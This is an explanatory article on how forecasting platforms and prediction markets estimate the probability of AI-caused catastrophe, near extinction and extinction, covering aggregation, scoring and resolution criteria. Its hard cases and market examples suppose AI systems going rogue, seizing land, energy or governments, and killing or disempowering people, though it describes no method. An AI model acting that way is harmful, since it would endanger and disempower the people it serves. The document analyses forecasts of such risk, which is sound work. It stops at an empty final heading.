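# AI catastrophe and extinction forecasts on prediction markets and forecasting platforms

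## How forecasting platforms turn many opinions into one probability

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect many people's estimates of how likely a future event is and combine them into a single published probability. Several carry questions on whether artificial intelligence will kill a large share of humanity, or all of it. One of the oldest extinction questions, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, covers any cause. A user named jzima (2017) posted it on the platform Metaculus. In November 2025, the combined forecast from about 1,700 people was 1%.

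That 1% is roughly the middle estimate when Metaculus ranks everyone's estimates from lowest to highest and gives recent ones more weight. It isn't a frequency, because there are no past human extinctions to count, and it wasn't produced by a model of AI development or nuclear war. It also isn't the share of people who expect extinction. Other platforms get their percentages from trading, so those numbers are prices.

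### Catastrophe, near extinction, extinction

The probability depends heavily on the disaster in the question. Tamay (2018), another Metaculus user, asked whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. The forecast was 35% in August 2025 and still 35% in November, with 413 forecasters. Metaculus therefore displayed both 1% and 35% in the same month for outcomes that a headline could describe as doom.

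A global catastrophe is an event or period in which at least 10% of humanity (in some questions, more than 10%) dies within five years. Today that would be more than 800 million people. Near extinction, a term from a series of Metaculus questions, means a global catastrophe after which the population falls by at least 95% within 25 years. The name is a bit misleading, since around 400 million people could survive. Extinction means that no humans are left alive, though in some questions it means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

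Humanity can't go from eight billion people to zero by 2100 without losing at least 10% of the population in some five-year period. The probability of catastrophe must therefore be at least as high as the probability of extinction, so a 1% forecast for extinction is consistent with a 35% forecast for catastrophe.

### Scores, play money and cash

Metaculus users enter probabilities rather than place bets. They can revise a forecast at any time while the question is open, and they receive a score after the site's administrators rule on what happened. This ruling is called the resolution, and the written rules for making it are the resolution criteria. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the incentives for forecasters: yearly accuracy leaderboards, tournaments with cash prizes or medals, and the wish to be right.

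Manifold is a play-money market that gives each new user 1,000 units of a currency called mana, which users cannot convert into cash. Traders spend mana on YES or NO shares, and each share in the correct outcome pays 1 mana when the market resolves. According to the company, traders compete for prestige. Anyone can easily create a market on almost anything, including AI extinction. The creator normally decides how it resolves, using their own judgment, and moderators overturn the decision only in exceptional cases. Two markets with near-identical titles can therefore have different creators, rules and judges.

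Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. On Kalshi, which operates under a US federal licence, a YES contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 63 cents is read as a 63% chance. Polymarket's shares also trade between $0 and $1, through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. The probability Polymarket displays may not match a price at which anyone can trade. If the best offer to buy is $0.34 and the best offer to sell is $0.40, the site displays the midpoint, 37%. If the gap is wider than ten cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead, however old that trade is.

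### Why a price can stand for a probability

Suppose a YES share pays $1 next Friday if some event has happened by then, and it trades at 20 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects to get back 30 cents per share on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 10% buys NO shares at 80 cents because he thinks they are worth 90, which pushes the YES price down. In general, someone who believes the probability is q expects to make q − p on each YES share bought at price p. The incentive to trade disappears only when p equals q. Traders who disagree push the price in opposite directions until demand for YES and NO shares balances.

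The payout date affects the price. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, so a share that pays a dollar then may trade near 61 cents even if everybody is certain the event will happen. Treating the price as a probability also assumes that winners can collect, and nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out (the payout problem). Kalshi lists more ordinary reasons why prices stray from probabilities: fees, thin trading, limits on traders' capital, and people who buy a contract as insurance against the event.

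Even under those conditions, it is unclear whose probability the price represents. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that little theory supported reading prices as probabilities. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied with conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief, and showed that the price is usually close to that average across a broad class of models. How close depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary. This approximation is good enough for an election priced at 55%, but less reassuring for an event that some traders put at 0.1% and others at 50%.

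Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined over 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices are informative and become more accurate as a market nears its close. They also found a favourite–longshot bias, long familiar from racetracks, in which cheap bets win less often than their price implies. A contract on human extinction by 2100 would be very cheap and decades from closing, so both findings suggest its price would be less reliable as an estimate of the probability.

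### Why a score can reward honesty

Metaculus has no prices, so it needs another way to get people to report what they believe. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely would expect to score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting 80%, but 0.80 by reporting 100%.

The logarithmic scoring rule repairs this by taking the natural logarithm of that probability instead. If she believes the chance is q and reports p, her expected score is

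q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), whose only solution is p = q. Any other report lowers her expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through the same 80% belief using the site's Baseline score, a rescaled logarithm on which a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecaster who honestly reports 80% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, for an average of +28. Understating her belief at 70% lowers the average to +24. Overstating it lowers the average to +21 at 90% and to −34 at 99%, where she gains 99 points if the event happens but loses 564 if it doesn't.

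The forecaster who says 99% scores best whenever the event happens, but she scores −564 the one time in five that it doesn't, so overstating her confidence is a bad idea. Metaculus also computes a Peer score, which compares each forecaster's logarithmic score with everyone else's on the same question. The incentive to report an honest probability still comes from the logarithmic score.

Forecasts of rare events depend on that penalty more than forecasts of common ones do. Moving a forecast from 1% to 0.1% barely improves the score if the event never happens and worsens it greatly if it does, so the incentive to be honest comes almost entirely from the rare bad outcome. Every outcome therefore has to produce a score that somebody receives. The economist Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the forecaster's usual discipline, to "set a deadline and wait", is not wholly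 satisfactory when the prediction is the death of all humans.

Metaculus also limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 100,000 has to either enter a figure at least 100 times too high or not forecast.

### From 1,700 forecasts to one figure

Metaculus displays a community prediction, which is a weighted median of users' latest forecasts that favors newer ones. Metaculus orders the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with N forecasters, roughly √N of them have to enter or change a forecast to shift the community prediction substantially.

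For the extinction question, √N is about 41. If all 1,700 forecasts were still active, the newest 55 or so would carry half the total weight. The number of forecasters shown beside the question therefore overstates how many opinions the 1% depends on at any moment, and a few dozen new forecasters responding to an alarming news story could move it.

By default, the site withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user reaffirms it. For a question that opened in 2017 and closes in 2100, that is about eight years.

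Using a median has a larger effect than any of this. An early snapshot of Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, apparently from late 2024, shows 44 forecasters with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. Half the weight sat at or below 1%, so the other half must have averaged at least 37%. Eight people at 99% and everyone else around 1% would produce these numbers, and so would twenty-odd people scattered between 10% and 70%. Either way, readers who see only the displayed 1% can't tell that some forecasters thought the outcome quite likely. By October 2025, the question, written by the user lbiii (2024), had 76 forecasters and a community prediction of 2%.

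That gap also appeared on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. In a snapshot from about the same time, forecasts from 70 people had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%.

Metaculus prefers the median because a few extreme forecasts hardly affect it, which is useful on a question that anyone can answer for free. Someone who enters 99% as a joke or a protest shifts the mean of 44 forecasts by about two percentage points and may not move the median at all. But if the high forecasts are sincere, and the reader has no grounds for trusting the low forecasters more, the mean is the better summary because it treats each forecaster as equally likely to be right. For AI extinction, the choice between mean and median can change the answer more than tenfold, and arithmetic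 alone can't determine which to use.

It also complicates comparisons between sites. If market prices sit near traders' average belief, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz argue, a market made up of those 44 people would probably settle well above 1%, though the price would also depend on how much each of them staked. A Manifold price several times higher than a Metaculus figure could come from the same spread of opinion.

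### The weighted figure that Metaculus retired

Metaculus used to calculate a second number, the Metaculus Prediction, which is often quoted in older articles. It used a model to weight each user by past accuracy and to correct for habits such as overconfidence, whereas the community prediction treats novices and veterans alike. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024. Past values are still visible in the site's Aggregation Explorer, but the headline percentage on a question is now always the community prediction.

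Metaculus compared its weighted forecast with the community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The weighted forecast scored 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108. This very small gain was measured only on questions that could be resolved, so it doesn't show which of the two was more accurate about extinction.

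A platform can only combine forecasts from people who answered the question, and who those people are may matter more than the formula. In *Mantic Monday 1/29/24*, Scott Alexander (2024) noticed that Metaculus forecasters gave 11% to "Paperclipalypse", one of five scenarios for AI's future, which by his reading required human extinction before 2050. The site's direct question on extinction by 2100 stood at 1.5%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because extinction by 2100 must be at least as likely as extinction before 2050. Alexander guessed that different groups of people had answered the two questions. The format may also have contributed, since the first question had forecasters divide 100% among the five scenarios, while the second let them simply enter a number close to zero.

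## Checking what a question counts as an AI catastrophe

The two Metaculus questions that Alexander compared were both about human extinction, but many forecasts of an "AI catastrophe" describe different kinds of events. In an expert study of AI risks reported by the University of Queensland (2026), a catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A computer failure that caused more than $100 billion in losses but hurt nobody would qualify. On Metaculus, a disaster that killed 700 million people within a few months would not count as a global catastrophe.

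Five details in the resolution criteria determine what a forecast covers: how many people have to die, over what period, by what date, from what cause, and who makes the ruling.

### How many deaths

Some questions set a low threshold for catastrophe. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers any malfunction that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Manifold has markets with thresholds of 1,000 deaths, one million deaths, 5% of humanity (about 410 million people) and one billion deaths.

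Some questions accept financial damage in place of deaths, but the amount equivalent to one death varies widely. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. One of the dashboard's thresholds for AI incidents is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which works out at $2.2 million per death. The Queensland figures work out at $100,000 per death, so a disaster could reach the financial threshold with far fewer than a million deaths.

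*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a Manifold market with the same two thresholds as the Queensland study. Traders thought this market was more likely to resolve YES than one on 100,000 deaths alone, which the post attributes partly to the monetary threshold and partly to a looser rule about cause. A reader asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese model DeepSeek went viral would count as damage. The $1 billion market excludes falls in share prices, but some of the other markets don't mention them.

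At the top of the scale, two questions with 10% thresholds can still measure different things. Tamay's question, the parent of the Metaculus catastrophe series, measures how far the population shrinks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute report on its 2026 expert panel, instead takes everyone living when a five-year period begins and requires more than a tenth of them to be dead when it finishes.

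A sudden disaster would meet both definitions if it killed around 820 million people, but the thresholds differ for a slow one. Births currently outnumber ordinary deaths by roughly 70 million a year, so if births carried on as usual, a disaster spread evenly over five years would have to kill about 1.2 billion people to shrink the population by a tenth. Around 300 million of the people alive today will die in the next five years anyway. If those deaths count towards the institute's 10%, the disaster itself would only have to kill about 520 million. The institute presumably means deaths from the catastrophe, but the wording in its report is ambiguous.

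Extinction questions often use 5,000 survivors as the cutoff, which has some scientific basis. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a meta-analysis in which the median estimate of the smallest population that can sustain a species in the wild was 4,169 individuals.

### Over what period, and by what date

A five-year limit excludes gradual disasters, even very large ones. If the population fell by just under 10% in every five-year period for 60 years, only about 28% of it would be left (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28), but the decline would not count as a global catastrophe. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* has a shorter limit of three months. The under-5,000 question on Metaculus sets only a deadline, so a slow decline would count if the population fell below 5,000 before 2100.

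Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* combines deaths from different AI systems if the incidents fall within 365 days. Only the earliest applicable year resolves YES, so the price beside 2050 covers only the years since the previous option, 2045. The chance of a million deaths by 2050 is the sum of the prices for all options up to and including 2050.

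A question's scheduled resolution date can come before the end of the 25 years that the definition of near extinction allows. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021) has a near-extinction question for "other" risks that resolves at the end of 2124, which leaves enough time. The AI version on Metaculus is scheduled to resolve in June 2101. If an AI catastrophe struck in 2090, the 25 years would run until 2115. Metaculus could postpone its ruling, but forecasters have to guess whether it would.

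### Caused by what

The AI question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the criteria require the disaster to result "principally from the deployment" of one or more AI systems. This definition doesn't require the AI to malfunction, although the term "failure-mode" suggests it. The word "principally" matters more, because it rules out disasters in which AI was one contributor among several.

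The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead counts catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause". Lawyers generally use that phrase to exclude remote causes, but FRI defines it broadly. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), an FRI study of which events would change people's minds about AI risk, includes any event that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. The Metaculus under-5,000 question uses the same definition.

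A but-for test is easy to pass, since most events have many causes they couldn't have happened without. It will become easier as AI spreads. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated pandemics and nuclear war as substantial risks in their own right. Two people could therefore expect the same disasters and still report different probabilities for an AI catastrophe.

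Manifold's million-deaths market is much stricter. The AI's actions must be "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators". The market excludes incidents in which operators knew of the risk and ignored it, and deaths from human decisions in which AI was merely a tool, such as in war. Taken literally, these rules may exclude the scenario the market's title brings to mind. The heads of several AI companies have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, so if one of their systems went rogue, it would be hard to argue that the operators couldn't have predicted it.

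Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* resolves to whoever developed the AI system "most causally responsible" for extinction. If a human used the AI as a tool, its developer is still held responsible unless the AI's role was trivial. If another AI built the fatal system, the responsible developer is the one that made the last human-designed system in the chain. If several systems were each necessary, all their developers are correct answers.

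### Four hard cases

These differences are easier to see with specific disasters:

- A terrorist uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic kills 15% of humanity in two years.
- An AI-run early-warning system reports missiles that don't exist. A president orders a nuclear strike, and the war kills 15% of humanity.
- AI takes control of most land and energy in 2035. Over the next 60 years the population falls steadily from eight billion to three billion, partly through hunger and partly because people have fewer children.
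- AI takes control of every government and never gives it back, but kills nobody.

The market on developers applies only to extinction, so in that column we assume the pandemic and the war kill everyone. No platform has had to rule on a case like these, and the verdicts are interpretations of the questions' wording.

| Case | Metaculus: "failure-mode" | Forecasting Research Institute: "proximate cause" | Manifold: a million deaths | Manifold: developer responsible |
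| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorist with a chatbot | Probably not | Probably | No | Yes |
| False alarm, then nuclear war | Unclear | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Decline over 60 years | No | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Disempowerment without deaths | No | No | No | No |

The Metaculus series has a separate question on biotechnology and bioengineered organisms, which seems to fit the terrorist's designed pathogen better. Under FRI's definition, whether the attack counts depends on if the terrorist could have carried it out without the chatbot. Timing may also matter, because help given 18 months before the release could fall outside the one-year limit.

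The creator of Manifold's $1 billion market set a different rule when users asked about human misuse. A disaster counts if someone tells an AI to cause it and leaves the details to the AI, but not if the AI serves as a "research assistant" without overall control. As criminals hand more of their planning to AI agents, more of their crimes will count under this rule, even if the number of deaths stays the same.

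The nuclear case fits "failure-mode" well, since a deployed AI system malfunctioned. But nuclear war has its own question in the same series, and an administrator would have to decide whether the principal cause was the false alarm, the president's order or the existence of the weapons. The case clearly counts under FRI's definition, because there would have been no war without the alarm. The million-deaths market excludes war and human decisions. The predictability clause might still exclude the case even if the system had launched the missiles itself, because false alarms are a well-known danger.

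In the third case the population falls by about 8% in each five-year period, which is too slow to count for Metaculus and probably for FRI, unless ordinary deaths count towards FRI's 10%. The market with the strictest rule on cause is still the most likely to include this disaster, because hunger on that scale would surely kill a million people within a 365-day period.

People who trade on these questions don't seem to find the scenario far-fetched. Kendiukhov reported in *AI Doom Markets* that "Gradual resource monopolization / slow squeeze" was the leading answer in his Manifold market on how AI would kill everyone, ahead of an engineered pandemic. A commenter pointed out that nobody can profit from a correct answer there, so the market is closer to a poll. Still, a slow squeeze could continue for decades without meeting the usual definition of a global catastrophe.

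None of the four rules covers disempowerment without deaths, the main worry for some people. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Hadshar notes that this is strictly broader than the extinction definition in FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament. The new FRI dashboard has a separate forecast for AI-enabled human disempowerment.

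Disempowerment is hard to turn into a question that someone can resolve. McCaslin and colleagues wrote resolvable criteria for a local version, such as an AI system cutting off at least 1% of a country's people from their financial assets for a year, or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election. These events would be warning signs, far short of a permanent loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* considered outcomes such as very low self-reported well-being, but that measure could miss a takeover that left people comfortable. A forecast based on deaths would also miss it, so for anyone who fears such a takeover, the published number covers only part of the risk.

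### When there is more than one catastrophe

The Ragnarök cause questions seem to be written for at most one global catastrophe before 2100. Suppose a natural pandemic kills 12% of humanity in 2040 and an AI system kills 15% of the survivors in 2080. An administrator deciding whether "the" catastrophe was due to AI could go by the first catastrophe, the deadliest, or whether any of them was due to AI.

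The problem is larger when catastrophes are more likely. Suppose AI and all other causes each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2100, and each is equally likely to come first. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 36%, and the chance of both is 4%. AI's share is 20/36, or 56%, if any AI catastrophe counts, but 18/36, or 50%, if only the first catastrophe counts. Multiplying the second share by 36% gives an AI risk of 18%, when the true figure is 20%. This error is small, but if both chances were 50%, the same calculation would give 37.5% instead of 50%.

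Metaculus' summary of the series doesn't resolve this. It multiplies the overall chance of a catastrophe by the share for each cause, then computes a total assuming the events are independent. Two independent catastrophes can both occur, but a single "due to" question has no obvious way to count the second. Real catastrophes probably wouldn't be independent, since a pandemic that killed a billion people might set AI development back by decades.

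Two smaller disasters could also cross the 10% threshold together when neither would alone. For example, a pandemic could kill 6% of humanity and an AI failure another 5% within the same five years. The pandemic would be the principal cause, but AI would arguably also count as a cause under a but-for test, because there would have been no catastrophe without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) avoids most of this problem by asking directly for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, so an AI catastrophe still counts if a pandemic happens first.

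### Who makes the ruling

For smaller disasters, the criteria can rely on outside evidence. A Manifold market on 1,000 deaths uses an official report or an article from a major news organization. Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* requires a consensus of authoritative sources. If none emerges, it resolves N/A, which voids the market. Consensus would be hard to reach because governments and companies would have strong reasons to dispute the disaster's cause.

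After a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, Metaculus might well still have administrators and many countries would still have statistical offices, but it could take years to tell a 9% fall in population from an 11% one. After near extinction, survivors could in principle resolve the question, but they would need population estimates, a working website and a reason to do it. A few thousand scattered survivors might not know how many others there were.

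Some creators have tried to plan for this. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves N/A if humanity is extinct. If civilization has collapsed, it either resolves N/A or goes to the Manifold team, assuming the team still exists. Another Manifold market depends on a poll of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences in 2100, and its creator has asked whoever is in charge then to follow the original plan as closely as possible. Kendiukhov's list includes a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

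Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction by AI highly likely, commented on the market about 5% of humanity that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. That leaves the "relatively narrower and not very likely-seeming case" in which half a billion people die and Manifold can still settle its markets. He thought this would most likely involve somebody using an AI short of superintelligence to build a pandemic, and asked whether that would count. Rob Bensinger made a similar point about Manifold's billion-deaths market, saying he thought very few people expect the site to survive such an event.

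Another user asked Yudkowsky why he expected AI to kill either nobody or everybody, with so little in between. Metaculus forecasters also seem to think intermediate death tolls are more likely than he does, since in August 2025 they gave near extinction well under even odds if an AI catastrophe occurs. But if Yudkowsky is right, the event in the market's title is much more likely than a YES resolution. Someone who believed there was a 20% chance of AI killing everyone before 2030, and a 1% chance of it killing 5% of people while Manifold kept running, would give the event in the title a 21% chance, but only the 1% could lead to a payout.

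## Calculating the risk from Metaculus's linked catastrophe questions

Metaculus's Ragnarök series has no forecast of the chance that AI causes near extinction this century, but readers can calculate that chance from three of the series' other forecasts. Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, started the series in October 2018 under the username Tamay. He wrote the question about a 10% fall in population and put it at the top of the series.

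The questions below it cover whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, nanotechnology, or climate change and geoengineering. Metaculus later added questions on natural pandemics and "other risks". Each cause also has a question on whether that kind of catastrophe, if it occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95%. Recovery from a loss on that scale could be very slow. On Metaculus's *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020), 56 forecasters expected humanity to take about 1,300 years to return to a billion people.

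The questions on cause and severity call for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another happens. A 25% forecast on the AI cause question means a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened, not a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Multiplying the three forecasts

The chance that AI causes near extinction is

P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(near extinction, given an AI catastrophe)

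The latest available forecast for the first factor is 35%, from November 2025. For the second, Metaculus had 25% in June 2026, with 468 forecasters. For the third, Metaculus had 30% in autumn 2025, with 309 forecasters. This gives:

- AI catastrophe: 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 8.8%
- AI near extinction: 0.0875 × 0.30 = 0.026, or about 2.6%

Besiroglu illustrated earlier forecasts from the series as 1,000 runs of the century. With the latest figures, 350 runs would include a global catastrophe. AI would cause the catastrophe in about 88 of those runs, and about 26 of the 88 would end in near extinction.

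The three probabilities can be multiplied even if the events aren't independent, because the second and third are conditional. The second is the chance that AI is the cause if a catastrophe happens, and the third is the chance of near extinction if AI causes one. Metaculus used the same method for its own table of risks in February 2021.

All three figures should be dated, because the result can change a lot in a few months. Forecasts of 35%, 27% and 22% from August to October 2025 give about a 9.5% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 2.1% chance of near extinction. The 22% is from August, and by late October that forecast had risen to 30%, which raises the chance of near extinction to 2.8%.

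Nobody on Metaculus actually forecast 2.6%. It is a product of three medians, and it may not match what any forecaster believes. Imagine that only three people answered all three questions:

- The first thinks a catastrophe is likely (60%) but expects a nuclear war, so she gives AI a share of only 10%. She puts near extinction at 30% if AI is the cause. Her own answers imply a 1.8% risk of AI near extinction.
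- The second thinks a catastrophe is unlikely (10%) and gives AI a share of 25%, but he expects an AI catastrophe to kill nearly everyone (80%). His answers imply 2.0%.
- The third gives 35% to a catastrophe and thinks AI is the most likely cause (60%), but expects most people to survive it (5% for near extinction). Her answers imply about 1.1%.

The medians are 35%, 25% and 30%, the same figures used above. Their product is 2.6%, which is higher than any of the three people believes the risk to be.

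### How far the answer moves

Metaculus shows a range beside some community predictions, from the lower quartile of forecasts to the upper quartile, which contains about half of the forecasts. In August 2025 the range on Tamay's catastrophe question was 10–60%. The range for AI's share was 10–50%. The most recent range for near extinction is older and probably too high for today. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reported it as 15–87.5%, when the median was 50% rather than 30%.

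The table starts from the latest figures (35%, 25% and 30%) and changes one factor at a time to the lowest and highest values in its range. The last row changes all three together.

| Factor changed | Range | AI near extinction, low end | AI near extinction, high end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | 10–60% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| AI's share | 10–50% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Near extinction, given an AI catastrophe | 15–87.5% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
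| All three | | 0.15% | 26% |

Changing a single factor moves the answer by a factor of five or six. Changing all three moves it by a factor of 175.

The last row isn't the range that contains the middle half of forecasters' views on AI near extinction. If forecasters' answers to the three questions were independent, only one forecaster in 64 would be in the bottom quarter on all three. The answers are probably related, though, because someone who thinks advanced AI will be uncontrollable has a reason to give high figures on both AI questions, and perhaps on the catastrophe question too.

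If forecasters split into camps like this, multiplying the averages understates the average of their individual estimates. Suppose half are at the low end of all three ranges and half are at the high end. Their estimates of the risk of near-extinction from AI would be 0.15% and 26%, which average 13%. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying gives only 5.4%.

### Whether the causes add up to 100%

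If every catastrophe has one cause, the shares for all the causes should add up to 100%. The next table lists the latest available forecast for each share and each severity question, mostly from 2025. The last two columns show these forecasts multiplied by the 35% chance of a catastrophe.

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Near extinction, given this cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by 2100 |
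| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 25% | 30% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 7% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 23.9% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 1% | 3.2% | 0.03% |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 48% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Total | 111.6% | | 39.1% | 5.7% |

The shares add up to about 112%, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because the cause questions may cover more than one catastrophe before 2100.

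If the seven causes are independent, the chance of avoiding all seven catastrophes is 0.9125 × 0.9195 × 0.923 and so on down the fourth column, which comes to 67%. That leaves a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the 35% that forecasters gave directly. So the shares are coherent even though they add up to 112%, as long as more than one catastrophe can count.

In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), Besiroglu warns that one catastrophe could make another worse. The causes would then overlap more, and their shares could add up to even more than they do now.

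If the questions allow only one cause, the shares must add up to 100%. Scaling them all down to that total lowers AI's share from 25% to 22%, the chance of an AI catastrophe from 8.8% to 7.8%, and the chance of AI near extinction from 2.6% to 2.4%. This is a much smaller change than any in the sensitivity table, so the excess over 100% is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

The severity forecasts are less consistent. Metaculus also asks directly whether a global catastrophe, from any cause, would reduce the population by 95% or more. In October 2025, 43 forecasters put the probability at 10%. Multiplying this by the 35% chance of a catastrophe gives a 3.5% chance of near extinction from all causes, but the causes in the table add up to 5.7%. Both figures use the same thresholds for catastrophe and near extinction, so they contradict each other. Scaling the shares down to total 100%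 only lowers the 5.7% to 5.1%.

Most of the gap comes from "other risks", which contribute 1.7 percentage points. Only 33 people on Metaculus forecast their share, and 34 forecast their severity. Those 34 gave a catastrophe from these risks a 23.9% chance of causing near extinction, while 166 people gave a biological one 7%. Perhaps the 34 were thinking of asteroids or some unforeseen future technology. Without this row, the total would be 4.0%, fairly close to the direct forecast.

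AI accounts for 46% of the near-extinction total but only 22% of the catastrophe total. This is because forecasters think an AI catastrophe, though only slightly more likely than a nuclear one, would be six times as likely to kill almost everyone. They think a nanotechnology catastrophe would be deadlier still, with a 48% chance of near extinction, but nanotechnology hardly affects the total because they don't expect it to cause a catastrophe.

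### Near extinction beside extinction

The 2.6% risk of near extinction from AI is higher than the 1% that Metaculus forecasters gave to human extinction from any cause. The two figures are compatible because near extinction can leave 400 million people alive.

The forecast on Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* (2021) was 22% in October 2025, with 44 forecasters. Multiplying this by the 5.7% total from the table gives a 1.3% chance of extinction, and using the 3.5% from the direct question instead gives 0.8%. The published 1% is between these two results. The forecasts for near extinction and extinction are therefore quite consistent, even though different people made them and the 22% forecast was 29% in an earlier snapshot.

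This agreement depends on using the same 22% for every cause. The share could be higher for AI, because an AI that had killed 95% of humanity might still be around to kill the rest, whereas a virus would run out of people to infect. If more than 38% of AI near extinctions ended in extinction before 2100, the risk from AI alone would exceed the 1% forecasters gave to all causes together.

The 2% forecast for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 is harder to reconcile with the others, because it is twice the forecast for extinction from any cause. They could both be right if some people survived until the end of the century in at least half of the cases where AI reduced humanity to that level. But *Probability of AI-caused disaster* says extinction is very likely once so few people are left.

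The survivors would probably have to hold out for more than a year or two. Metaculus also asks when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300, and the median answer from 71 forecasters was July 2046. Survivors of a disaster around that time would have to last more than fifty years.

The same 2% is high compared with the 2.6% for AI near extinction. Together, the two figures imply that about three-quarters of AI near extinctions would leave fewer than 5,000 people, whereas forecasters gave only a 22% chance of extinction after a fall below 400 million from any cause. The under-5,000 question has a looser rule on what AI must have done, which could explain some of the difference. It also had far fewer forecasters than the extinction question. The 1% and the 2% are consistent under the questions' definitions, but a well-informed person would be unlikely to give both answers.

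### The 12.16% and 3.66% figures

A post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site where many users work on catastrophic risks, described what seemed to be a larger inconsistency. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave extinction before 2100 a probability of 0.3%. According to the post, the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%, based on the community prediction, or 3.66% based on the Metaculus Prediction, the retired figure that gave more weight to accurate forecasters.

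A different way of combining forecasts could produce a gap of that size, because fairly small differences on each of the three questions become large when multiplied together. If the weighted figure were a third lower than the community prediction on each question, the product would be 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or 30%, of the original, the same as the ratio of 3.66% to 12.16%.

But the 12.16% is probably the risk of a catastrophe, not of near extinction. In September 2023 Besiroglu published an updated table with columns for catastrophe and near extinction, both based on the weighted figure. If the causes are independent, the catastrophe column gives a 12.16% chance of at least one catastrophe. The near-extinction column adds up to 3.66%. Both numbers match the post's exactly, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The post seems to have compared the risk of losing 10% of humanity with the risk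 of losing 95%, and wrongly presented the difference as a disagreement between the two aggregates.

The aggregates did disagree, though apparently by less. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* put the community prediction for a global catastrophe at 24%. A reply explained that the weighted figure was lower, but still above the 14% total for the individual causes. The community prediction was therefore at most 1.7 times the weighted one.

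That leaves the forecasts of 0.3% for extinction and 3.66% for near extinction, which are compatible if one near extinction in twelve (about 8%) ends in extinction. Someone who replied to the post compared later forecasts of 0.5% and 3.5% and also pointed out that the answers can differ because the questions do. Forecasters have since given a higher chance, 22%, that a near extinction would end in extinction, but this discrepancy is a far smaller problem than the original comparison suggested.

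### Different people on each question

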